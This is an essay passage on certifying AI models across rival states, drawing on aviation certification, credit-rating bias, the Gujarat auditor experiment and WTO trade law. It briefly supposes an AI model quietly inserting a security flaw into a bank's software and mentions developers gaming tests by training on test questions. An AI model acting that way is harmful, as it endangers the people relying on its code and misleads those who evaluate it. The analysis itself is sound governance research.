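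The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005, but putting it into practice for aircraft designs required a later set of procedures (FAA, 2018). The FAA, the American regulator, fully reviews the first Chinese application in each special class, such as gliders, airships or drones, and then records where it still needs more confidence (*Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building*, 2017). The European Union's agreement with China dates from May 2019. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of an agreement* (2018) describes it as based on mutual trust and a comparison of the two sides' rules, so that each can issue its own certificate without repeating all of the other's assessments.

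### Grading the regulators

An importing state that relies on a foreign regulator needs a way to judge that regulator. ICAO audits its member states with standard questions about eight elements of oversight, which include aviation law, staff training, inspections and the handling of known safety problems. A state's score is the share of applicable questions it satisfies. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67% for 2022 to 2024. Accident investigation scored lowest of the eight subject areas audited, at 56.05%.

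China scored 90.19% in its 2024 audit. According to a paper by its regulator, CAAC (2025), preparation began in October 2021. The team for airports alone had 77 members and 203 assigned tasks, and CAAC invited five senior ICAO auditors to hold a rehearsal. It also wrote or revised 40 documents, including rules on subjects where it had none. A regulator that prepares by writing missing rules improves its oversight, at least on paper, unlike an AI developer that trains its model on the test questions. The audit is weaker evidence of whether inspectors apply those rules when no auditor is watching, and it does not assess any particular aircraft.

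Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, a team typically spends a week with the foreign regulator and works through a public checklist built on ICAO's eight elements. A country that meets the standards for all eight goes into Category 1, and any other goes into Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot start flights to the United States or begin selling seats jointly with American airlines, and those already doing so cannot expand. These restrictions apply even to safe airlines, because the grade is given to their government.

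The first assessments found deficiencies in two-thirds of the regulators examined. By 2022, 90% of the rated countries were in Category 1, which the Federal Register (2022) presents as evidence that the programme works. The programme probably puts pressure on governments, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the FAA removes countries from the list when they have no flights to the United States and little contact with the FAA. The FAA shortened the period before removal from four years to two because it found that older information was unreliable. It also decided that when it tells a country of serious concerns, it will freeze that country's services at current levels and stop accepting the country's certificates under bilateral agreements until the matter is settled.

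The FAA's grades do not follow American alliances closely, although a national programme could easily become a political weapon. The FAA downgraded Mexico, a neighbour and major trading partner, to Category 2 in 2021 and restored it to Category 1 in 2023. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) listed China in Category 1 in April 2025, during a tariff war between China and the United States.

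### The C919 in Europe

The state-owned manufacturer COMAC built the C919 to compete with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. China's regulator certified it on 29 September 2022, more than five years after its first flight, and it entered service on 28 May 2023, according to Newsbeast's *Επιτυχής η πρώτη επιβατική πτήση του αεροσκάφους C919*. COMAC hoped to get a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2025. In April of that year EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, ruled this out and said certification should come within three to six years, Business Recorder reported. The European certificate would then come between 2028 and 2031, about five and a half to eight and a half years after the Chinese one.

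Accounts conflict over COMAC's application. ch-aviation, reporting the same interview, wrote that EASA had worked with COMAC for several years but that the company had not yet formally applied. Yet EASA's pilots flew the aircraft from Shanghai that November, and flight tests belong to the third of EASA's four steps, so either COMAC applied soon after the interview or the report was mistaken. HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定* quoted an unnamed source as saying that the reviewers had found software problems in how the crew and the aircraft interact, but that these needed only small corrections.

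By July 2026 the C919's flight tests were nearly over. Two sources cited in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) said that the pilots had deliberately stalled and spun the aircraft, and warned that certification was not imminent. The first heavy maintenance checks began around the same time and would give inspectors evidence of how the airframe ages. EASA's validation was still in progress on 20 November, according to *Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026).

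Some in China see protectionism in this timetable. ChinaTravelNews' *EU to certify China's C919 in 3-6 years* (2025) called it "a tactical delay". The European Union has an interest in protecting Airbus, but Airbus also sells many aircraft in China and assembles some there, so an unfair refusal could cost the company a great deal. EASA has a plausible technical reason to work slowly, since it has never validated a large Chinese airliner and has no service record from foreign airlines to draw on. It has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the time is due to protectionism and how much to technical work.

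European approval matters outside Europe because smaller regulators often use an American or European certificate as a basis for their own review. *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred* (Chen, 2026) reports that an executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said the C919's opportunities would grow with Western certification. COMAC has reportedly not applied for an American certificate. China has sought acceptance country by country, mostly for the C909, a smaller regional jet. According to Wu, Indonesia required evacuation demonstrations and 100 hours of proving flights before it let a local airline use the C909. Laos issued its own acceptance certificate, and on 9 November Thailand signed a memorandum on accepting products that China has approved. No foreign airline had yet introduced the C919.

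A European certificate would not solve COMAC's engine shortage. The C919's engines come from a joint venture of America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. Báo Mới's *Máy bay C919 Trung Quốc thoát cảnh ngừng bàn giao* quotes a source who said COMAC has to ask the American government to approve the export of each engine. In November 2026, finished airframes stood in Shanghai without engines, and COMAC expected to deliver about 15 aircraft that year instead of the planned 28.

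### The 737 MAX in China

China imported the 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified in 2017. Other regulators accepted the FAA's work. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
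|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

China's regulator explained that both aircraft were new and had crashed shortly after take-off, and that it would not tolerate safety hazards. On the same day, the FAA told foreign regulators that it had no data to justify a grounding. It grounded the MAX two days later, citing satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site. China and the United States were in a trade war at the time, and China may have welcomed the chance to show its independence. But the technical explanation is much stronger, because the decision idled almost 100 aircraft belonging to Chinese airlines, the largest MAX fleet in any country, and dozens of other governments also grounded the MAX within days.

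China's delay in lifting the grounding is harder to explain. Its regulator had required that it approve the design changes, that pilots receive new training, and that investigators establish the causes of the crashes. It made a test flight in August 2021 and accepted Boeing's changes in December, more than a year after the FAA and ten months after EASA, which had done its own review. In September 2021 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, accused Beijing of stopping its airlines from buying Boeing aircraft. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. Pandemic restrictions, which had kept demand low until shortly before, could alone explain this last delay. The public evidence does not show how much of the earlier delay was due to caution and how much to leverage.

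In April 2025, Chinese airlines refused new Boeing aircraft even though the aircraft's certificate was still valid. Boeing's chief executive said the reason was the tariffs.

The crashes also changed how regulators treated each other. In October 2019, a review by ten aviation authorities, including China's, found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, so it never had a full picture of the system. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Foreign regulators had trusted the resulting certificate. EASA responded by doing its own examination of the corrected aircraft instead of relying on the FAA.

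### Which of these conditions AI models meet

Regulators can accept each other's aircraft certificates partly because their rules are similar. ICAO's standards state common objectives, and each country writes its own detailed code or adopts another country's. In 1957 ICAO added detailed specifications to its standards, but states were slow to agree on more of them, and by 1970 the existing ones applied only to aircraft of the 1950s. ICAO concluded that the specifications had been too close to binding, and in 1972 it decided to drop them. There is no common set of objectives for AI models yet. China's filing system mainly tests a model's political output, while CAISI mainly tests its capabilities. ICAO's history suggests that rivals might first agree on a short list of dangers to test for and let each state choose its test methods.

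Aircraft designs are also stable enough to justify years of review. The C919 that EASA certifies in 2028 or later will be largely the aircraft that China certified in 2022, and any design change in between needs approval. Reviews that slow would be useless for AI models, which developers replace every few months. Some states speed up the approval of design changes by approving the organisation that designs the aircraft as well as each design. A rating body could partly solve the problem by doing the same with AI developers. But this requires trust in the developer, and the FAA's reliance on Boeing shows that such trust can be misplaced even within one country.

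Unlike an airframe, a downloaded model does not wear out. But anyone can alter a copy without approval, whereas an airline legally needs an approved design to modify an airliner.

Accidents gave China the evidence to overrule the FAA. A crash is impossible to hide, flight recorders preserve data from the flight, and ICAO's rules let the countries that designed, built and registered the aircraft take part in the investigation. Serious failures of AI models are easier to miss. If a model inserts a security flaw into a bank's software, the bank may never find it, or may not know which model wrote the code. The provider of a hosted model keeps the records, and a company that runs its own copy may keep none. An importing state would have to require companies to report incidents and preserve records before it could challenge an exporter's certificate as China did.

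Finally, the two sides in aviation need each other. China needs Western engines, Boeing and Airbus need Chinese customers, and airlines everywhere want routes to the United States, which is why a Category 2 grade hurts a country's airlines. Each side therefore has a reason to keep the system working, but each can also exploit the other's dependence, as the engine licences and the refused Boeings show. A state that imports hosted models has similar leverage because it can block the provider from its market. A proposal for an international AI body relies on this kind of pressure and borrows ICAO's practice of judging countries instead of products.

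Downloaded models offer much less leverage, because they need no spare parts or landing rights and often earn the developer little. They are also harder to withdraw. China could ground its MAX fleet in a day because every aircraft had a registration number and a known operator. No regulator has such a register for copies of GLM-5.2, so a state that discovered a dangerous fault could order only the users it knew about to stop using the model.

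## Whether a rater's home country and paymaster bias its ratings

Testers at a body that rated AI models might favour their own country or whoever pays them. Foreign regulators took a similar risk when they accepted the American certificate for the 737 MAX, even though Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work. Research has found that credit rating agencies rate their home country almost one step higher than its economy and politics seem to justify. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. An experiment that changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors cut false reports by about 80%.

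### The home advantage in sovereign ratings

A sovereign credit rating is an agency's opinion of how able and willing a government is to repay its debts. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, which all have American roots, dominate the business. The top rating is AAA. Some investors are allowed to buy only bonds above a certain rating, so even a one-step downgrade can make borrowing more expensive for a government.

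Fuchs and Gehring, in *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, collected monthly ratings of 143 countries and territories by nine agencies from six home countries, covering January 1990 to June 2013. They converted the ratings to a 21-point scale and estimated an equation of this form:

rating = *β* × home + economic factors + political factors + agency effect + month effect + error

"Home" is 1 when an agency rates the country where it has its headquarters, and 0 otherwise. The economic factors include income, growth, debt and past defaults, and the political ones include democracy, the rule of law and conflict. The agency effect accounts for agencies that are stricter with every country, and the month effect accounts for events that move all ratings at once. The home advantage, *β*, was 0.95 points over the whole period and 1.7 points from September 2008, when the financial crisis made risks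 harder to judge.

Agencies also favoured countries that resembled their own. From September 2008, a country that shared an official language with the agency's home country was rated about 0.8 points higher. Countries where the home country's banks had more money at risk were also rated somewhat higher. The evidence that agencies favoured their governments' political allies was weak.

Fuchs and Gehring tested whether the bias arises because home agencies know their own country better. Better-informed agencies should be the first to change a rating when conditions change, but home agencies seemed to react more slowly than foreign ones. An office in the rated country should reduce the disadvantage of speaking a different language, but it did not. Accounting for how openly each country publishes information made no difference either. For the German agency Feri, however, the effect of language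 disappeared once they added survey data on how much Germans trust people from each country. They conclude that analysts see the same risks more optimistically in countries they trust, although the trust data covered only one agency and a limited set of European countries.

The home advantage remained in the strictest comparison, which used only the ratings that different agencies gave the same country at the same time. A country's special strengths, such as the dollar's worldwide role, cannot explain a gap between two agencies' ratings when both agencies know about them.

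### Later studies of bias

*Are credit rating agencies regionally biased?* (Yalta and Yalta, 2018) found that the big three agencies had a strong bias towards the United States but none against particular regions. All three have American roots, so the study cannot show whether foreign agencies also favour their own countries. *Why rating agencies disagree on sovereign ratings* (Bartels, 2018) compared four agencies and attributed their disagreements to uncertainty and different methods rather than home bias.

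A common weakness of this research is that the result can depend on which economic and political factors the researcher includes. In *Penalties and Premiums in Sovereign Credit Ratings*, Kapstein, Rexer and colleagues (2024) used a machine-learning method to choose the factors. Of 24 country characteristics, 17 were linked to higher or lower ratings at first, but only 10 still were after adjusting for the chosen factors. The big three agencies overrated members of Western groups such as the G7 and the European Union, and underrated Asian and Latin American countries. They were also too optimistic about African countries, contrary to a frequent complaint.

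Researchers also disagree about whether geopolitics biases ratings. In *Bias or ignorance?*, Dähler (2020) argues that agencies favour their home country's allies, and that the effect should appear once researchers account for factors such as hidden debt. Ioannou, Keenan and Wójcik studied 132 countries in *Credit rating agencies' views on China's Belt and Road Initiative* and found that Chinese investment lowered a country's rating only if the country had officially joined China's infrastructure programme. They call this a geopolitical bias, but joining may also bring real financial risks.

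Credit ratings could be tested for bias by checking which governments later defaulted, but there are few cases to check. Loussouarn and Vasse (2025), in *Sovereign Credit Ratings in Developing Countries*, counted only 51 defaults by rated governments between 1990 and 2023, too few to compare regions reliably. A rating body for AI would also have few known failures at first, so it could not rely on accidents to show which of its testers were biased.

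The evidence that raters favour their home country is fairly strong, and the evidence that they favour its allies is mixed. The size of either effect may be different for AI. An analyst's trust has less influence on a benchmark with a fixed scoring rule than on a forecast of a government's willingness to pay its debts. But people still choose the benchmarks and decide how serious a jailbreak is, and CAISI's critics object more to its choice of tests than to its calculations.

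### Dagong, China's alternative

Chinese officials often accused the big three of bias after they downgraded China. Dagong, a private agency founded in Beijing in 1994, responded in 2010 by starting to rate governments, according to Kapstein and colleagues. Its main shareholder and president, Guan Jianzhong, was a former government official.

*China Rating Agency Offers Alternative Risk Assessments*, a news report, said that the Chinese agency Dagong rated China AA+, three steps above Moody's and S&P. Like the Western agencies, it rated Switzerland, Australia and Singapore AAA. In the 2013 comparison by Fuchs and Gehring, Dagong rated the United States A, five steps below Moody's AAA. It gave Brazil, Russia, India and China higher ratings than the big three agencies did, and it rated Malaysia, which often votes with China at the United Nations, two points higher on average.

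These gaps do not show which side was right. Agencies on both sides had reasons to please their home governments, since a regulator must recognise an agency before banks can use its ratings to calculate how much capital they need. The United States refused Dagong that recognition in September 2010. The American agency S&P described a $5 billion government lawsuit as retaliation for its 2011 downgrade of the United States, though the suit could also have had merit.

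Dagong's downfall had more to do with money than nationality. In August 2018, during a wave of defaults on Chinese corporate bonds, China's securities regulator barred it for a year from rating debt on the stock exchanges, and the body that oversees the interbank market suspended it too. DW's *China suspends Dagong ratings agency* reported that Dagong had sold consulting services to companies it rated and had given investigators false information. *Dagong Global Bumped Up Bond Issuers Ratings for a Bonus, CSRC Charges* (Chen, 2018) reported that it had taken payments from 31 companies to raise their ratings.

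In April 2019 a state-owned company took over 58% of Dagong, according to Caixin Global's *State Firm Takes Over Disgraced Credit Rating Agency Dagong* (2019). The new owner may have been less tempted to sell good ratings, but state ownership also made it harder for foreigners to see Dagong as independent of Beijing. A second national rater can show where the first may be biased, even if it is no more honest.

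### Bias inside international bodies

Using an international organisation instead of two national agencies may not remove bias. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank jointly grade poor countries' debt as low risk, moderate risk, high risk or in distress. Their staff start from fixed thresholds but may adjust the result. *The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* (Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim, 2025) examines 1,013 of these assessments, covering 78 countries from 2005 to 2024. After allowing for economic conditions, it finds that countries aligned with the United States received better grades and countries aligned with China received worse ones.

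Countries that hide their debts may prefer to borrow from China, which could explain the pattern without any bias. To test this, Cheng and colleagues looked at a 2010 reform that raised China's share of IMF votes by 2.3 percentage points. If hidden debt were the whole explanation, the reform should have made no difference, but the disadvantage for countries close to China shrank in some forecasts afterwards. The results are preliminary, and those for growth forecasts are mixed, but they suggest that a rating body's voting rules can affect its grades even if no government tells the staff what to write.

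### When the rated company pays

Until the early 1970s, investors paid credit rating agencies for their ratings. The agencies then switched to charging the issuer, the company or government that sells the bonds. Under this "issuer-pays" model, everyone can see the rating for free, but the agency depends on the party it judges for income and can lose business by being strict.

The danger was greatest for securities that banks built from thousands of home loans. A few banks brought the agencies a lot of this work and could take it elsewhere. The agencies rated many of the securities AAA, so cautious investors bought them. When borrowers stopped paying, the ratings collapsed and the losses spread through the banking system. The American commission that investigated the 2008 crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models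 also underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so how the agencies were paid was not the only cause.

Issuers can push ratings up even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each misjudge a security by a random amount, with a standard deviation of one step. If the issuer publishes only the highest of the three ratings, that rating will be about 0.85 steps too high on average. This practice is called rating shopping. An AI developer could do the same by hiring three testers and publishing only the most favorable report.

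American and European reforms after the crisis tried to limit these conflicts, but regulators have since punished all three big agencies for breaking the new rules, as Loussouarn and Vasse note. The problem seems smaller for sovereign ratings. Fuchs and Gehring found no sign that governments that paid got better ratings, though other studies have conflicting results. Governments' fees are a tiny part of the agencies' income, so an agency loses little income by offending a government.

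### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire a certified auditor every year. An audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who cheated. But factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while auditing a textile plant properly would have cost the auditor around 40,000, so some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had not taken.

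Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
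3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeated ones earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges secretly repeated the auditors' readings there too. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. For 73% of the factories, auditors reported readings just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention.

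Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better firms. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders.

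The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not assign that change at random. Two years may also be too short for auditors and re-checkers to learn to collude.

### Rules for a neutral rater

These findings suggest several rules for a body that rates AI models, with varying support:

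| Rule | Evidence | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Developers pay into a pool, which pays testers a fixed fee | Gujarat experiment | Direct, but only as part of the package |
| The rating body assigns the tester | Gujarat experiment | Direct, but only as part of the package |
| Other testers repeat a random sample without warning | Gujarat experiment | Direct, but only as part of the package |
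| Testers earn more for accurate results | Jump in the second year in Gujarat | Suggestive |
| Testers may not sell advice to developers they rate | Dagong's suspension | One case |
| Re-testers do not know whose model they are testing | Home bias in credit ratings | Inference |
| Testers come from several countries | Home bias in credit ratings | Inference |

All of the direct evidence comes from factories, so applying it to AI is an inference. The payment rules probably transfer best, because a developer that hires its own tester has the same power as a factory that hires its own auditor. But Gujarat's regulator could force factories to accept an assigned auditor and punish them for bad results. A rating body for rival countries would have neither power unless importing states made a model's admission depend on its rating.

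Random re-tests deter cheating even when they are fairly rare. If a tester falsifies ten results and the rating body has a 20% chance of repeating each one, the tester has only a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, chance of escaping detection. Re-tests would be easier for open weights than for factories, because a file of weights stays the same while pollution changes from day to day. But a re-test with the same questions would repeat any weakness in them. Paying testers to agree could also discourage one of them from reporting a danger that the others had missed.

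Hiding a model's origin from the re-testers would make it harder for them to favour their own country. They could score answers without seeing the developer's name, but a model's style, or what it avoids saying about Chinese politics, may reveal where it comes from.

Fuchs and Gehring recommend ratings from agencies in different countries, but they did not test whether this works. Suppose an American and a Chinese tester each give models from their own country one extra point, and the rating body averages their scores. American and Chinese models both gain half a point, so the comparison between them is fair, but an equally good French model ends up half a point behind both. The body would need testers from other countries, and it should publish each tester's scores so that importing states can see where the testers disagree.

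### Independence against access and skill

A rating body independent of both rivals may know less than the national testers it is meant to replace. CAISI and UK AISI, for instance, could test American models with their filters off. Governments also hold secret information about cyberattacks and biological weapons that they would hesitate to share with an organisation that employs the other side's citizens. Even the IMF and the World Bank rely on the governments they assess for much of their data, and some of those governments hide debts, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

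The credit rating evidence answers this objection only in part. Home agencies did not seem to be better informed, but much of the data about a country's economy is public, while much of what a tester wants to know about a closed model is not. An agency's size also matters. Around 2012 Moody's had about 6,800 employees and Feri about 50. Bartels found that a small agency paid by its subscribers appeared more independent than the big three, but its ratings were more volatile.

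A rating body could have national institutes run the tests that need special access, while it assigns and pays for the work and repeats a sample of the tests. If it had enough skilled staff, it could repeat almost any test of an open-weight model on its own computers. For a closed model, the developer or its government would have to give whoever repeats a test the same access the first testers had. If they refused, the body should say on the certificate that nobody outside the exporting country had checked the result.

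## The proposal for an international body that certifies countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify that a country regulates its AI industry to an agreed standard. Members would refuse goods made with AI from countries without a certificate. Because the organization would judge governments instead of models, it could work without the access that a rating body needs to test closed models, which the exporting state may refuse. By December 2026 no group of states had founded it. Similar threats of exclusion have made smaller countries change their laws, but the threat is much weaker against the United States or China. A certificate for a whole country also reveals little about any one of its models.

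### What the organisation would certify

The twelve authors, two of whom worked at Microsoft, expected countries with advanced AI industries to start licensing them. The organisation would set minimum standards for these national rules. In their example, a country would have to license:

- the training and release of models above a certain size, for instance 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training
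- the firms that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not provide computing power to unlicensed firms or projects

The numbers were only illustrations, and 10²⁴ is low by current standards. DeepSeek V3 took about three times as many operations.

The organisation would check whether a country had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. The regulator, not the organisation, would deal with the developers.

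Members would then back the certificates with trade rules. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. The ban could cover both an AI model from such a country and a car that the model helped to design. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips to uncertified countries, and could still withhold chips from certified ones for other reasons.

### Why members would enforce the bans

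Agreements between states often fail because a country that punishes a violator by ending trade bears the loss alone, while every member shares the benefit, so each prefers to leave the punishment to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making such trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would lose its own certificate and its access to the other members' markets. Enforcement would become the default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

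Suppose, for illustration, that the organisation has ten members. Trade in AI goods with an uncertified country is worth 3 a year to each member, and each member's ban adds 0.5 to the safety of each of the ten. If all ten ban the goods, each gains 10 × 0.5 − 3 = 2. But whatever the others do, a member that imposes a ban gives up 3 and gets back only 0.5 from it, a net loss of 2.5, so without a penalty nobody imposes one. Now suppose that access to each fellow member's market is worth 1 a year, and that a member that refuses to impose the ban loses its certificate and with it access to the other nine markets. Refusing would lose it 9 instead of 2.5, so it prefers to impose the ban.

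The threat works only while members believe the others will carry it out. If a member expects no more than two of the other nine to cut it off, it expects to lose at most 2, so it keeps trading with the violator. Trager and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, warning that if a key state left, others might follow until the agreement weakened or collapsed.

The threat can also fail against a leading supplier. Suppose trade with the uncertified country is worth 12 to each member, and each ban adds 1.5 to everyone's safety because that country's models are more dangerous. The ten members would still gain 3 each from a joint ban. But each member loses 10.5 by joining the ban and only 9 by giving up its certificate, so it keeps importing.

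### Shipping rules and money-laundering lists

The plan takes its method partly from aviation, where ICAO audits states and countries with large markets enforce the results. Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, audits whether its members apply its rules but cannot punish them. Ports enforce the rules by detaining ships or turning them away. Trager and colleagues note that ships can also face costly inspections and delays after dealing with ports in a non-compliant country, so the penalty affects that country's trading partners too.

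But ports also inspect individual ships. Under the main shipping conventions, they hold ships from non-member countries to the same rules as ships from member countries. A country gains no advantage by staying out of the conventions, yet its well-kept ships can still enter. The import ban in the 2023 plan makes no exception for a careful developer in an uncertified country.

Shipowners can also choose a lenient regulator by registering their ships abroad. Panama and Liberia have built large fleets by registering ships for foreign owners. AI companies can move too, as Manus did from China to Singapore, and some would probably look for the certified country with the weakest enforcement.

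The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the existing body most similar to the proposed organisation. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. It assesses countries against 40 recommendations and also judges whether their rules achieve 11 practical outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" list and the worst on a "black" list, which makes banks elsewhere more cautious about dealing with them.

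The Philippines changed its law under this pressure. In June 2000 FATF put it on an earlier list of "non-cooperative" countries, because it had strict bank secrecy and no law against money laundering. FATF threatened countermeasures unless the country passed such a law by 30 September 2001, and President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo signed the Anti-Money Laundering Act on 29 September. FATF found the law too weak, partly because banks had to report only transactions above 4 million pesos, then about $80,000. After another threat, the Philippines lowered the reporting threshold to 500,000 pesos in March 2003. FATF took the country off the list in February 2005.

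The case shows that a list can lead a country to change its law within months, but that the first new law may do little. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with the recommendations rose across countries, from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The figures are therefore evidence that FATF changes rules, but not that it reduces crime.

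### Control, inspections and secrets

A state that controlled the organisation could use it against a rival. Trager and colleagues want a board that includes technical experts, civil society, and states with and without leading AI industries. They suggest reserving some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. This would give both the United States and China a say. They leave open whether the organisation should be part of the United Nations or independent. An independent body could act faster, but fewer countries might accept its authority.

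The organisation would also have to update its standards quickly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that the main international standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years. It finds that a smaller forum including both the United States and China would be best suited to standards that build trust, such as incident response plans. The paper suggests leaving safety thresholds to like-minded countries. Without common thresholds, however, a certificate could confirm that a country has a regulator but not that the regulator stops the same models as regulators elsewhere.

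Small countries could ask the organisation to inspect their AI firms. This would be cheaper than setting up their own agencies, and outsiders might trust the result more. Each country would still impose any penalties itself. Countries with leading developers would inspect their own firms, so that foreign staff would not see how those firms train models.

Certifying countries protects secrets more simply than the methods for testing a rival's product, but setting the standards could still reveal some. To set a sensible limit on training computation, for example, the organisation would need to know how efficient the best training methods have become. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, which began to use national intelligence reports after inspectors missed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The IAEA let only a few staff see the material and punished leaks. A state could also recommend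 a standard without giving the technical reason. Trager and colleagues concede that this would be less persuasive, and a rival might well suspect a trick.

Another drawback of the arrangement is that rivals have to trust each other's officials. If only American officials inspect American firms, for example, China has to trust their account. The organisation could examine each country's laws and procedures, but the exporting government would keep much of the evidence that a suspicious importer wants.

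The plan excludes AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues leave it out because private companies lead the field, governments are already discussing civilian rules, and arms control tends to be slow. The exclusion makes agreement easier but creates a loophole, because a government could move a sensitive project under its defence ministry. A commercial model that the army later buys would still count as civilian under the plan's definition, which depends on who directs the work and for what purpose.

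### Whether trade law permits the bans

In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the bans would be compatible with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Members may restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as the restrictions are not arbitrarily discriminatory or disguised protectionism. If another member challenged a ban, the WTO would weigh the importance of the aim, the ban's contribution to it, the harm to trade, and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect effective bans to pass because members would base them on agreed international standards.

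An older dispute, which the appendix does not discuss, makes this less certain. In the 1990s the United States admitted wild-caught shrimp only from countries that it had certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the way the United States applied the rule, partly because it turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used the required turtle-saving device. The United States then admitted such shipments and accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective. It won a further WTO ruling in 2001.

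China could make the same complaint on behalf of a developer whose model had passed every safety test but whose government had no certificate. It could also argue that testing the model would be a less restrictive measure than banning it. The bans would be easier to defend if models from uncertified countries could enter by passing a test.

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers requirements for goods. Members must not treat imports worse than similar domestic goods or similar goods from other countries, and they must normally base their requirements on international standards where suitable ones exist. They must also accept foreign test results whenever possible, if satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. A suspicious importer can use this condition to refuse a rival's test results, though it should have reasons for its doubts. Azevedo (2025)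 examines how the agreement could reduce conflicts between national AI laws through early notice of new rules and common standards.

The proposed organisation's standards would count as international standards under WTO rules only if all WTO members could join it. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to recognise a dolphin-protection scheme as an international standard-setter because countries could join only by invitation. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with perhaps a few major countries. A small group would be quicker to set up, but its membership would have to be open to all WTO members from the start.

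Hosted models are services, so they fall under a different treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services. Each member listed the services it would open to foreign suppliers, and many of these commitments date from the 1990s. The Appellate Body has read such commitments broadly. In 2009 it held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings also covered distribution over the internet. A member that has made no commitment on a service can generally keep foreign suppliers out, but it must still treat all foreign countries alike unless an exception applies. A member that recognises one country's certificates must also give other countries a fair chance to show that theirs deserve recognition.

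It is unclear which treaty covers a downloaded model. AI built into a car or robot crosses the border as part of a good, but downloaded weights could count as a good, a service or a licence to use intellectual property. WTO members have disagreed about downloaded software and other digital products since 1998. If weights are goods, the rules on standards and foreign tests apply, but if they are services, the importing state's obligations largely depend on commitments it made decades ago. It is also unclear whether a free download counts as trade. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* checks the European Union's AI Act against both treaties, and a government planning an import ban would have to check the ban against both as well.

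### The security exception

A government could also defend a ban on grounds of national security. The WTO treaties let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The appendix quotes these words but does not discuss the conditions that follow them. Apart from cases that involve nuclear material or military supplies, the action must come in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". WTO panels, which hear disputes first, have insisted on deciding for themselves whether such an emergency exists:

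| Dispute and year of the ruling | Did the panel find an emergency? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, 2019 | Yes, the conflict with Ukraine since 2014 | Russia could use the exception |
| Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster, 2020 | Yes, the break in relations with Qatar | The exception covered obstacles to hiring Saudi lawyers, but not the failure to prosecute piracy |
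| American tariffs on steel and aluminium, 2022 | No, a worldwide glut of metal was not enough | The United States lost |
| American labelling of goods from Hong Kong, 2022 | No, the tension over Hong Kong was not grave enough | The United States lost |

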